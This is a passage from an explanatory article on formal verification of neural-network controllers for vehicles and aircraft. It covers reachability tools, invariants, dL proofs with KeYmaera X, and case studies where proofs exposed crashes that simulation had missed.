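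Functions such as the cosine still need an approximation. A Taylor model represents a quantity as a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that is wide enough to cover the polynomial's error. For small headings, cos θ is close to 1 − θ²/2, and the error is at most θ⁴/24. If |θ| ≤ 0.2, as after the robot's first control period, the remainder is below 0.00007. If the set has spread to |θ| ≤ 2, the remainder is 0.67, which is large for a function whose values lie in [−1, 1]. A loose set therefore produces a large remainder, which makes the next set even looser. JuliaReach uses Taylor models, and CROWN-Reach combines them with linear bounds on the network.

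Adding terms fixes the problem for the cosine, but not for every function. Xie and Alanwar's simplest example is 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. Its Taylor series around 0 converges only for |x| < 0.2. At x = 1 the true value is about 0.04, but the degree-10 Taylor polynomial gives about −9.4 million, and raising the degree increases the error. Xie and Alanwar replace the Taylor polynomial with a Chebyshev polynomial, which they fit to the whole interval instead of a single point. At the same degree, the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the function's true range, while the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide.

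The problem affects controllers that blend two modes with a smooth switch. A sharper switch narrows the set that a Taylor polynomial can cover, and that set is narrowest at the switching point. Xie and Alanwar report that changing only the polynomial moved some specifications from unknown to proved. In their 280 paired runs on plants made of sums and products, the two methods returned identical sets because neither needs an approximation there.

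### Cutting the set into pieces

Another remedy is to split the set into pieces and analyse each one separately. Splitting at zero is enough to resolve the one-number example. On [0, 1], ReLU(x) is x and ReLU(−x) is 0, so both linear bounds equal the true function, and the next x lies in [0, 0.5]. On [−1, 0], it lies in [−0.5, 0]. Interval arithmetic gains less from the same split, because it still pairs x = 1 with the command for x = 0 and gets [−0.5, 1] from the right-hand piece. It needs 20 equal pieces to reduce the one-step radius to 0.55.

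Branch-and-bound automates the choice of where to cut. In the usual procedure described by Li and colleagues, the tool first looks for a counterexample by moving many candidate inputs step by step towards a violation. If that fails, it bounds the whole box. If the bounds are too loose, it cuts the box in two and bounds each half, then keeps cutting every piece that it can neither prove nor refute. The tool proves the property by proving it for every piece. If time runs out first, the verdict is unknown.

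The choice of cut matters a great deal. A simple rule halves the longest edge of the box. A better rule multiplies each edge's length by the slope of the linear bound in that direction and halves the edge with the largest product, since a long edge loosens the bounds only slightly if the output hardly depends on it. The tool can also split a neuron by treating positive and negative inputs to its ReLU as separate cases, because the ReLU is exactly linear in each.

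Cutting the starting set also removes a cause of unknown results that is unrelated to loose bounds. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents the verifier CLIPPER and uses a reach property that lets each run enter the goal at its own time. The standard check is stricter because it requires the entire computed set to be inside the goal at a single step. If runs that start on the left pass through the goal at step 20 and runs that start on the right pass through it at step 25, the check fails even when the computed sets are exact. After the starting set is cut between the two groups, each piece can pass the check at its own step.

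The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state numbers being split. At 20 pieces per edge, one state number gives 20 pieces, four give 160,000 and twelve give about 4 × 10¹⁵. In a comparison by Akinwande and colleagues, immrax split the navigation robot's start positions into a 15 × 15 grid, and the result was still inconclusive. Only two of the robot's four state numbers vary at the start. For the competition's quadrotor, where six vary, the same resolution would take 11 million pieces. A good rule for choosing cuts avoids many of them, but the worst case still grows exponentially.

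An efficient method that decides every case is unlikely to exist. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, recount proofs that it is NP-complete to decide whether a single pass through a ReLU network can take any input in one flat-sided set to an output in another. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network.

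For a piecewise-linear plant and a fixed number of steps, a tool can in principle compute the reachable sets exactly, because a ReLU network turns a flat-sided set into a finite collection of flat-sided sets. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, compute exact sets for loops in which one recurrent ReLU network is the controller and another models the plant. They use hybrid zonotopes, which include factors limited to −1 or 1 that record whether a ReLU is on or off. The number of on–off combinations can double with each such factor, so the user can cap how many the tool keeps. The tool then replaces some of the undecided ReLUs with looser bounds, choosing which ones by how much area the bounds would add. Even without a cap, the sets are exact only for the network model of the plant, and the plant itself may behave differently.

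### CLIPPER: cutting inside the loop

Verifiers that handle only the network already bound thousands of pieces in parallel on graphics processors. CLIPPER (September 2026) adds the plant to this calculation. It first encloses each nonlinear term of the plant, such as ν cos θ, between two surfaces made of flat facets, then loosens each surface to a single plane. These planes have the same form as linear bounds on a ReLU, so CLIPPER can join the network and plant of every control period into one chain and pass linear bounds through all of it.

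By default, it computes a box at each step and starts the next step from that box, which is quick but discards how the state variables depend on each other and on earlier states. When a check fails, it can instead bound the state at that step directly in terms of the starting state. In the example of the turning square, computing a new box at each turn gives bounds that reach 16 after eight turns. Bounds in terms of the starting state return the original square, because eight rotations in a row are still a linear function.

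CLIPPER can also cut the set at an intermediate time, for example into runs whose heading is above or below some value at step 15. On two benchmarks, with 96 pieces each, these cuts gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than cutting only the start box did.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on twelve instances from the 2025 verification competition, after replacing the continuous motion of each plant with fixed time steps. Four specifications were false, and for those they measured only how long each tool took to compute its sets. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to prove the other eight, with a dash where it reached no proof.

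| Instance | State numbers | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
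| Navigation, standard network | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – |
| Navigation, robust network | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – |

CLIPPER proved the most specifications, six of the eight, but CORA was faster on the unicycle and on both navigation instances. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that this is because the reachable set rotates with the heading in those plants, and CLIPPER reports boxes while CORA uses zonotopes. The number of state variables explains only part of the difficulty, since no tool could prove spacecraft docking, which has only four, the same number as the cart.

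The two navigation rows have the same plant, start box and layer sizes, and differ only in how the network was trained. The developers trained the robust network to withstand deliberately disturbed inputs. CORA proved the specification about 36 times faster for the robust network than for the standard one, and CLIPPER about 8 times faster. Training choices can therefore affect whether a verifier returns a proof or an unknown within its time limit.

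CLIPPER never split a neuron in any of the twelve instances. Its rule for choosing cuts always estimated a greater benefit from splitting a state, because most of the looseness came from the plant. On the unicycle, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons could be either on or off during the first pass over the sets. The networks and start boxes were small, so the finding may not carry over to larger ones. But it suggests that for this kind of benchmark, faster network verification alone would not remove many unknowns.

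### Working backwards from the goal

All the methods so far compute forward from the starting states, but a verifier can also work backwards, computing which states lead into the goal or the forbidden region. *BernBRS* (2026) describes this direction as notoriously difficult and less studied. One reason is that a network has no inverse. For example, the network ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 outputs 3 for every x up to 0.5, so a backward step from 3 must return an infinite set.

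Backward steps also need different approximations for different properties. For the earlier one-number plant with the goal [−0.1, 0.1], the states that reach the goal in exactly one step are [−0.2, 0.2]. If a tool computes the smaller set [−0.15, 0.15], every state in it reaches the goal, so a proof can rely on it. If the tool computes the larger set [−0.3, 0.3], the set wrongly includes x = 0.25, which moves to 0.125 and misses the goal. A reach property needs an inner approximation, one that fits inside the true backward set. A safety property needs an outer approximation, because a proof could miss a collision if the set omits some of the states that lead to it.

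FABRIC (March 2026), by Akinwande and colleagues, computes both kinds and combines them with forward analysis. For an outer approximation, it starts with the machine's whole operating region and computes a box around the states that could enter the forbidden region in the next step or two. It repeats the calculation inside that box, where the bounds on network and plant are tighter, until the box stops shrinking much. For the car and attitude benchmarks, the boxes were over 40 times and over 2,900 times smaller in volume than those from an earlier tool, HyBReach-MILP, and took less time to compute.

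To find an inner approximation, FABRIC samples points from an outer approximation and keeps those whose next states all lie in the target. It then fits a box to these points and accepts the box only if a forward calculation proves that every state in it reaches the target.

FABRIC then divides the T steps of a run into F forward steps from the start and B backward steps from the end. To prove that the machine reaches its goal, FABRIC must show that the forward set at step F fits inside the backward inner approximation. To prove safety, it must show that no forward set up to step F touches the forbidden region, and that the set at step F also avoids every backward outer approximation.

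Meeting in the middle helps because the forward sets have had less time to grow. In the one-number example, linear bounds with α = 0.5 could not prove |x| ≤ 0.1 after five steps. After two forward steps, the computed set has radius 0.56. Three exact backward steps from the goal give [−0.8, 0.8], which contains that set, so the proof succeeds. But the benefit depends on how tight the backward steps are. With the same loose linear bounds, they would give only [−0.24, 0.24], and the verdict would still be unknown.

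In FABRIC's own tests, the benefit was a shorter running time. The table gives the seconds needed for the medium-sized network on each benchmark. A forward run proves both properties at once, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

| Benchmark | Forward only, both properties | FABRIC, reach | FABRIC, safety | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating actuator | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
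| Unicycle model of a car | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |

On the car, FABRIC took less than half the time, and with the largest network it was 3.7 times faster. It replaced only the last 3 of the car's 50 forward steps. The forward method joins up to ten steps into one optimisation problem, and the solving time probably rises steeply with each added step, which would explain why removing three saved so much. On the cart, FABRIC's extra work took more time than it saved. On the attitude benchmark, FABRIC was faster for safety but slower for reach, because each inner approximation needs its own forward checks. Akinwande and colleagues set F and B by hand and leave automating the choice to future work, so an engineer with a new problem can't tell beforehand whether the backward steps will save time.

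### What the finished proof covers

A successful proof covers every run from the given start box, for the given number of steps, under the given equations. The equations need particular care because FABRIC and CLIPPER both advance the plant in jumps, adding the rate of change times the time step. At a speed of 1, the navigation robot covers 0.2 units per jump. It could clip a corner of the obstacle between two computed positions even if all thirty lie outside it.

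The jumps can also change the verdict. The competition's single pendulum, which three tools proved to meet its specification under continuous motion, fails the corresponding specification when it advances in jumps of 0.05 s, as in CLIPPER's tests. Xie and Alanwar's proofs concern a stepped plant as well, though with a more accurate stepping rule. They describe how to extend such proofs to continuous motion. The verifier adds a bound on the stepping error at each reading and computes a further set for the time in between. (Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic is a separate source of error.)

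The time limit is harder to remove. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, notes that closed-loop verifiers cover only a finite time because their approximation errors compound from step to step. Better bounds would extend that time, but Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every loop with a ReLU controller, whether the loop ever enters a given target set.

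The proof that no algorithm can decide reachability for every loop needs only a trivial plant, whose next state is the network's command, and a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. Each pass through the network carries out one step of a simple computer with two counters. An algorithm that always answered the reachability question could therefore decide whether any given program on that computer ever stops, which is known to be impossible. A particular loop may still have a proof that covers unlimited time, usually based on an invariant, a set of states that the loop never leaves once inside it.

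## Proofs for unlimited time, and crashes that simulation had missed

With an invariant, a proof about a single control period is enough to show safety for unlimited time. Suppose a set S contains every permitted starting state and no forbidden state. Suppose also that from every state in S, the machine is still in S at the next reading and does not touch the forbidden region on the way. The same argument then applies to every later period, so the machine stays safe however long it runs.

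The one-number plant that halves x at each step shows how much easier this can be. Linear bounds with α = 0.5 were too loose to prove |x| ≤ 0.1 after five steps, but they do prove that every x in [−1, 1] moves to a point in [−0.75, 0.75]. That interval lies inside [−1, 1], so x never leaves [−1, 1]. The looseness doesn't accumulate because each step of the argument starts again from [−1, 1], not from the last computed set.

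The hard part is finding S. The set of all collision-free states usually won't work. If a car is 10 m behind a stationary lorry and moving at 30 m/s, it has not collided yet, but no command can prevent a collision, so S must exclude that state. *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies sets of states from which permitted commands can satisfy the constraints for all future time. A proof about a particular network must also show that the network chooses such commands.

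### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function h describes the invariant with a formula: the set S consists of all states with h(x) ≥ 0. For a plant that moves continuously, Li and colleagues give the condition

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −c h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some constant c > 0. The left side is the rate at which h changes as the machine moves. At the edge of S, where h is 0, h must not fall. Further inside it may fall, but more slowly the closer the machine is to the edge.

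As an example, a car moves along a line, and its controller sets its velocity v directly. Its position p must stay positive. With h = p, the condition becomes v ≥ −cp. If c is 2 per second, the car may approach zero at up to 6 m/s when it is 3 m away, but at only up to 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m away.

A Lyapunov function V proves that the machine approaches a target. It is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere, and in a loop that moves in steps it must satisfy

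V(next x) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x), for some κ between 0 and 1.

For the plant that halves x, V = x² works with κ = 0.75. From any start in [−1, 1], V is at most 0.25⁴, or about 0.004, after four steps, so |x| is below 0.1. A Lyapunov function can therefore prove a reach property, including its time limit, while a barrier function only proves safety.

Each condition is an inequality that must hold at every state in a set, so a verifier can check it with the bounding and cutting methods it already uses for networks, without following a chain of control periods. The tools that Li and colleagues describe accept only boxes as input, but S usually has curved sides, so they check a box around S for the statement "the condition holds, or the state is outside S". For continuous motion, the Lyapunov check also leaves out a small region around the target. The proof shows that every run enters that region and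 stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target.

Someone must still supply h or V, and one option is to train a second network to serve as that function and then verify it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, report that for continuous motion, earlier work had verified such learned barrier functions only for controllers with a single linear layer. Their method instead reuses invariants that control theorists have already proved for cars and aircraft.

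### From a proved rule to a question about the network

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for stating and proving facts about machines that mix computer decisions with continuous motion. A dL program can assign values, make arbitrary choices, test conditions and follow differential equations. The formula `[program] claim` means the claim holds after every possible run of the program. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, checks each step of a proof.

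Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with the same car on a line. Its controller runs at least once every T seconds, and the program repeats two actions any number of times:

1. Choose any velocity v that satisfies p + Tv > 0.
2. Let the car move at that velocity for at most T seconds.

The theorem is that if T > 0 and p > 0 at the start, then p > 0 after every run. The invariant is simply p > 0. After s seconds of a period the car is at p + sv. If v is zero or positive, that is at least p. If v is negative, the lowest position comes at the end of the longest possible period, where it is p + Tv, and the rule keeps this positive. The next period therefore also starts with p > 0. The rule never leaves the controller without a permitted command either, because v = 0 always passes. (Dividing by T turns the rule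 into v > −p/T, which is almost exactly the barrier condition with c = 1/T.)

The theorem covers every controller that obeys the rule, so researchers call the first action a control envelope. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a controller monitor, a formula that compares the values before and after the controller acts. For this car, the monitor requires that the controller leaves p unchanged, resets the clock and picks a v with p + Tv > 0. A vehicle can evaluate this formula while it drives. VerSAILLE, the method of Teuber and colleagues, uses it before the vehicle ever moves, by asking a network verifier whether

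p > 0 implies p + Tπ(p) > 0

for every input p. If so, the network inherits the theorem, and the car stays at positive positions for as long as it runs.

For example, suppose the network is π(p) = 1 − 2 ReLU(p). With T = 0.5 s and p > 0, the left side of the rule is p + 0.5 − p = 0.5, so the network satisfies the rule for every such p. With T = 1 s, the left side is 1 − p, so every p from 1 upwards is a counterexample. At p = 3, the network commands −5 m/s, and one second later the car is at −2.

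The verifier can check the network without the plant's equations because the dL proof already accounts for them. Checking a network alone normally establishes little about the closed loop, but it is enough here because the closed-loop proof determined which property of the network to check.

Rules for real vehicles can be nonlinear. Stopping distances, for example, contain squares of speeds, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues built NCubeV to check nonlinear conditions on ReLU networks. It encloses each nonlinear condition between piecewise-linear ones, divides the inputs into regions and passes each region to an existing linear verifier. When that verifier reports a violation, NCubeV finds the surrounding region in which the network is a single linear function, and an exact solver checks whether the original condition fails there. Given enough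 time, this procedure either proves the property or lists every region that contains a counterexample.

They first tried it on cruise control, where a car approaches another driving at constant speed. The invariant is that the gap is at least the braking distance. NCubeV found that a network with four layers of 64 neurons chose an unsafe command for about 3% of inputs. After they trained the network further on those inputs, NCubeV took 124 s to prove it safe for unlimited time, except in a small region where the car is almost touching the one in front. The team also ran four closed-loop tools from the 2022 verification competition on 0.009% of the same range of states. Only one proved anything. It took 711 s to show that the original network is safe for 0.1 s. The cruise-control benchmark suits VerSAILLE because an invariant for it already existed.

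A harder test was aircraft collision avoidance. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) had already found thousands of unsafe advisories by approximating the safe regions with straight lines. Teuber and colleagues used an existing dL proof to check networks that issue climb and descend advisories to pilots. They considered an intruder in level flight, with a separate case for each previous advisory. NCubeV proved the next advisories safe when the previous one was "do not climb" or "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. The "do not climb" proof needed the exact solver because the linear approximation produced false alarms. The other six cases each had between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one example, the network reverses an earlier advisory to climb, which leads to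 a near collision six seconds later. The two proofs don't extend to an intruder that is climbing or descending, since a partial search of such encounters found counterexamples in both cases.

### The highway study: the model

Prebet and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a public challenge from the 2025 ABZ conference, in which a neural network must drive a car on a highway without hitting nearby cars. The challenge supplied a written specification and a simulator called highway-env. The study analysed the network itself only in the single-lane case, where its car follows another.

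In the dL model, the front car may accelerate or brake at any moment within its physical limits. The rear car, which the network controls, reacts at least every T seconds. Its brakes may be weaker than the front car's, but it can always decelerate at rate b. The invariant requires a gap of at least one car length now. It also requires that if both cars braked now, the front car at full force and the rear car only at b, the rear car would stop more than one car length behind.

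The network chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. The monitor always permits braking. It permits the other two only if the car could follow that command for T seconds, then brake, and still stop in time. At speed v, holding the speed adds Tv to the distance needed. Accelerating at a adds

(1 + a/b)(Tv + aT²/2),

because the car both travels further before braking and brakes from a higher speed.

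An example shows how the monitor limits the network's choices. Suppose both cars are 5 m long and brake at 5 m/s², and T = 1 s. The rear car drives at 30 m/s and needs 90 m to stop, while the front car drives at 20 m/s and needs 40 m. The distance between the two cars' positions must exceed 55 m for braking to be safe, 85 m for holding speed, and 120 m for accelerating at 5 m/s². At 100 m the monitor therefore lets the network brake or hold speed, and at 60 m it allows only braking.

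KeYmaera X checks all the proofs in about three minutes. They hold for any values of the constants, so a team that retrains the network or changes the brakes does not need a new theorem.

Before training anything, Prebet and colleagues found that the simulator did not match its specification. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the configuration used for the challenge's ready-made networks, "brake" only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. A car driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore responds to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. Because no proof about braking could apply to those networks, the team switched the simulator to direct acceleration commands and trained its own networks.

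### Two networks that had driven well

The first network learned in the simulator's otherwise default traffic and drove there without fault. NCubeV then found 14,917 counterexample regions. The team simulated runs from representative states in these regions and found 538 crashes in default traffic, all of which braking would have avoided. They found 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop instead.

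For the second network, they added more dangerous situations to the training. In each control round, a car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop, and 80% of the starting states lay inside the invariant. They also used a smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with size, and they assumed that the car's brakes always work at full strength. This network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with braking traffic, but NCubeV still found 11,059 counterexample regions.

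| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cars covered by the check | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Time for the full list of regions | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes from those regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes from those regions, braking traffic | 3,593 | 8,713 |
| Crashes in 1,000 sampled test runs, braking traffic | 996 | 0 |

A counterexample region is a set of states inside the invariant where the network outputs a command that the proof does not cover. The car may not crash from there, because the front car may not brake or the network's next command may correct the error. For the second network, about 44% of the regions led to a crash in default traffic and 79% in braking traffic. The number of regions depends on how finely the network's creases divide the inputs, so the same large dangerous area can be counted as one region or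 as a thousand.

The crash counts are therefore not crash rates, and they can't be used to rank the two networks. The second network has nine times as many crashes in default traffic as the first, yet it did far better in the sampled test runs, although those were also easier because its brakes worked at full strength. Its 1,000 sampled runs without a crash are compatible with the 8,713 crashes. By the 3/n rule, those runs support a failure rate below 0.3% for starts drawn in the same way, whereas NCubeV chose its starts because the network misbehaves there.

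In a few of the second network's crashes, 181 in default traffic and 40 in braking traffic, the simulated car would have crashed even if it had braked as hard as it could, which contradicts the theorem. The simulator's time step was too coarse. With a finer one, full braking prevented these crashes, but in almost all of these cases the car still crashed under the network's own commands.

### Why the simulator had not shown the failures

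The simulator's other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which traffic researchers developed to study congestion. Cars that follow this model rarely brake hard, so the first network had almost no opportunity to learn what to do when the car in front stops suddenly. Tests in the same traffic were very unlikely to reveal this problem, and changing only the random seed would not have helped.

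Simulation also missed failures because of its starting states. The 538 crashes happened in default traffic, without unusual braking, from states in which the simulator seldom or never started. The simulator always gave the car its maximum braking power, although the specification allows weaker brakes, so the network learned to rely on stopping distances that the car might not achieve. For the second network, the team corrected the traffic and most of the starting states, but sampling still missed the remaining failures.

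The misleading "brake" action cannot explain the crashes of either network, because the team had removed it before training. Because of that action, however, testing the ready-made networks in the original configuration would have revealed little about the system in the specification.

Prebet and colleagues then tested whether the monitor could make the first network safe. They ran the network in braking traffic from 1,000 starts inside the invariant, with the car's brakes at their guaranteed minimum. In one version, a fallback controller took over whenever the network chose a command the monitor rejected. In the other, called a shield, the car used the network's most probable command among those the monitor permitted.

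| Version of the first network | Average reward | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 5.44 | 99.6% |
| Monitor with fallback | 16.47 | 0% |
| Shield | 16.47 | 0% |

The protected car's higher reward shows that it did not avoid crashes just by parking; the unprotected network earned 17.63 in default traffic. A full version of the shield also checks that the surroundings behave as the model assumes, and switches itself off if they don't. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have disabled the shield in most states, so the team checked only whether the state was inside the invariant. They also had to widen the speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced impossible speeds. The zero crashes are good evidence that the shield works in this simulator, but the theorem does not strictly cover a simulator that breaks its assumptions.

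Prebet and colleagues treated their model as correct and the simulator as faulty, but they say this will not always be right. They could have kept the simulator's original "brake" action and built a different dL model around it. They chose their model because it matched the challenge's written specification, but many projects have no such document. If drivers on a particular road behave like the simulated ones, a proof that allows for an emergency stop at any moment may require larger gaps than necessary.

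The findings depend on that choice to different degrees. The 538 crashes happened in the simulator's own traffic, so a defender of the simulator has to accept them or argue that a car would never be in those starting states. The 3,593 matter only if a front car can make an emergency stop, which real cars do. The regions that led to no crash depend most on the model's worst-case assumptions.

### A zeppelin in random wind

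Teuber and colleagues had found a similar failure a year earlier. They trained a network to steer a zeppelin around obstacles in a turbulent wind, and after 1.4 million training steps it flew 30,000 evaluation time steps without a crash. They expected to prove it safe, or nearly so, but NCubeV found that the network's commands were potentially unsafe across large parts of the input space. In 4.1 hours, NCubeV mapped all of those parts and confirmed real counterexamples in 72 regions.

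The evaluation had drawn the turbulence uniformly at random, independently at each step, and the network fails only under particular sequences of gusts. If a crash needs eight gusts in a row from the worst tenth of the range, the chance of drawing them from any given moment is one in 100 million, so 30,000 steps would almost certainly miss the crash. In real wind, a gust that pushes towards an obstacle often keeps pushing, which can make such sequences far more common outdoors than in the simulator.

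### When the controller rarely visits the dangerous states

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (2021), by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, gives figures relevant to the objection that a counterexample hardly matters if the machine almost never reaches that state. In the paper's simplified game, two aircraft fly towards each other at equal, constant horizontal speed, and each chooses a vertical acceleration at every step. One, the intruder, tries to hit the other. A network with two layers of 16 neurons controls the second aircraft, which can accelerate slightly harder than the intruder.

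They divided the possible states into 23.2 million small cells and sorted them by how much the next command matters. In a safeable state, the aircraft can still escape after the next step, whatever it does now. In a critical state, it can still escape only if it chooses the right command now. In an unsafe state, no command guarantees escape. A network that chooses correctly in every critical state therefore avoids every avoidable collision, so a verifier needs to check only the critical cells.

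Only 185,000 cells, or 0.8%, were critical. The verifier proved the network safe in 21,400 of them, about 12%, and found counterexamples in over 90% of the rest. Some of these counterexamples may be false alarms, because the condition it checked was deliberately strict. Only 9.9% of randomly sampled scenarios ever visited a critical cell. An aircraft that starts in a safeable state must pass through a critical one before it can become unsafe. So in the other 90% or so of scenarios, an aircraft that started in a safeable state never faced a decision in which one wrong command would have taken away its guaranteed escape.

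This is less reassuring than it sounds, because those scenarios don't show what the network would do inside a critical cell, though its commands may have helped keep the aircraft out of them. In the remaining tenth, the aircraft entered critical cells, and verification succeeded for the network in only about 12% of all such cells. These figures don't give a collision rate, because the aircraft may enter verified cells more often than unverified ones, and a real intruder usually isn't trying to cause a collision.

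How often a machine visits a state also depends on its surroundings. With the same weights, the first highway network drove without fault in default traffic but crashed in 99.6% of runs when the front car braked hard. An estimate of how rarely a failure occurs is only as accurate as its assumptions about traffic, wind or intruders, whereas a counterexample remains valid whatever traffic is assumed.

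A complete list of counterexample regions can improve such an estimate. If the model's assumptions hold, every run that starts inside the invariant and ends in a crash must pass through a listed region, because the theorem covers all the other commands. Engineers can therefore simulate realistic traffic, count how often the car enters a listed region, and concentrate further runs there. If the list were incomplete, those further runs could miss crashes that pass only through unlisted regions.

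Sometimes we can prove that the machine never reaches the bad states. The network π(p) = 1 − 2 ReLU(p) with T = 1 s broke the rule at every p from 1 upwards. But from any position between 0 and 1, its command moves the car towards 1 − p, which is also between 0 and 1, and the car goes no further than that before the next reading. The positions between 0 and 1 therefore form an invariant that contains no counterexample, so a car that starts there is safe for ever. Finding such a smaller invariant is harder on the highway, where another driver can close the gap at any moment.

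## Failures that proofs did not cover: waypoint navigation and a racing car

In the highway and zeppelin studies, proofs exposed failures that simulation had missed. Two real vehicles, however, failed even though the engineers had a correct proof and networks that drove well in simulation.

*Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, by Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues, describes an attempt to replace the path-following program of the Polaris MRZR, a self-driving US Army off-road vehicle, with a neural network. The existing program typically ran only at fairly low speeds and did not always follow complicated paths accurately. A separate planner gives the network a route as a series of waypoints, and the network has to drive from each one to the next.

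### Waypoints and turning points

A waypoint in this study consists of a position, the heading the vehicle should have there, a speed limit and a tolerance. It is feasible from a given starting state if the vehicle can reach it within the tolerance. A path is feasible if the first waypoint is feasible from the start and arriving within tolerance of any waypoint makes the next one feasible. This definition serves as a contract between the planner, which must request only feasible paths, and the controller, which must be able to follow every feasible path.

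The proof models the vehicle as a point on flat ground, and assumes that steering changes the curvature of its path instantly and that the controller can act at any moment. Kopylov and colleagues first described the vehicle by its position and velocity, but the resulting formulas were so large that attempts to simplify them with computer algebra software ran for hours. They then switched to two turning points, l and r, which are the centres of the tightest left-hand and right-hand circles the vehicle can drive. Both lie at the minimum turning radius R from the vehicle, at right angles to its heading.

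If the vehicle moves at speed v along a path of curvature κ, positive for right turns, then l moves at speed v(1 + κR) and r at speed v(1 − κR), both in the direction of the heading. When the vehicle drives straight, both points move at speed v. When it turns right as tightly as it can, κ is 1/R, so r stands still and l circles it at speed 2v.

The waypoint is at the origin, with its heading along the positive y axis. A vehicle that arrives perfectly has l at A = (−R, 0) and r at B = (R, 0). The vehicle has reached the waypoint once l is within 2ε of A and r is within 2ε of B, where ε sets the tolerance, so the test covers both position and heading. One of the paper's illustrations has R = 5 and ε of about 0.17, presumably in metres. There, a vehicle with exactly the right heading can be up to 0.34 m out of position, and the heading can be off by up to 3.9° if the position is exact.

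In the study, the safe region is the set of states from which the waypoint counts as feasible. The vehicle's heading must be within 90° of the waypoint's, and each turning point must stay out of a forbidden zone. The zones exclude vehicles that have passed the waypoint or are too close to correct their line. With the same values, a vehicle facing the right way is in the safe region if it is 10 m short of the waypoint and on its line, but not if it is 1 m short and 2 m to the right, because it would have to slide sideways to reach the waypoint.

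### What the two theorems establish

A safe command is a combination of steering and acceleration that passes a formula in the study. The two theorems are:

- If the vehicle is in the safe region and follows a safe command for the permitted time, it stays in the safe region.
- From every state in the safe region, either the vehicle has reached the waypoint or it has a safe command, which stays safe for some length of time.

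Kopylov and colleagues conclude that the vehicle can stay in the safe region until it reaches the waypoint. They checked the proof with KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the highway study. The proof took several person-months and was, as far as they knew, the largest safety proof anyone had done with that tool.

The theorems as printed do not prove that the vehicle can reach every feasible waypoint, although the paper also describes the result that way. If the vehicle parks 10 m short of the waypoint, its turning points stop moving, so it stays in the safe region forever and never arrives. Requiring it to keep moving would not fix this, because a vehicle 20 m short that drives exactly sideways also stays in the safe region indefinitely while getting further from the waypoint.

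A proof that the vehicle will arrive needs some measure of progress, such as a Lyapunov function, and the two theorems contain none. They do rule out dead ends, which are states in the safe region where every available command immediately takes the vehicle out of it. This leaves arrival possible, but doesn't show that any particular sequence of commands achieves it.

The second theorem also sets no minimum for how long a command stays safe. If the first command is safe for half a second and each later one for half as long as the one before, the whole chain lasts only one second. A real controller issues commands at fixed intervals, so each command must be safe for a full interval. The speed limit is missing too, since neither the printed safe region nor the definition of arrival constrains speed.

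An earlier study by some of the same people, *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019), treated arrival separately from safety. A motionless robot is technically safe, so the study includes a second theorem, which proves that the robot can always still drive the rest of the way to its waypoint. This theorem uses a second operator of differential dynamic logic, for claims about at least one run of a program instead of every run. It therefore shows only that a successful run exists, and a controller could still fail to produce it. The waypoints also carried no guarantee about heading.

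None of these theorems includes the network. Even a perfect proof that good commands exist would not show that the network picks them, and Kopylov and colleagues did not try to prove that it does. They relied on a controller monitor, derived from the proof as in the highway study, which would check each command and substitute a safe one when necessary. The monitor can keep the vehicle in the model's safe region, but it cannot by itself make the vehicle arrive, because a parked vehicle can also stay in that region.

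### Over 99% in the simulator

Training supplied the goal that the theorems lacked. At every step the network lost reward in proportion to

√(|l − A|² + |r − B|²),

which measures how far the two turning points are from where they should end up. It lost more for exceeding the speed limit. When the vehicle crossed the line y = 0, the network received a large reward if it had reached the waypoint and a large penalty, growing with the distance, if it had missed. Under this scheme a parked vehicle does badly, because it loses reward at every step.

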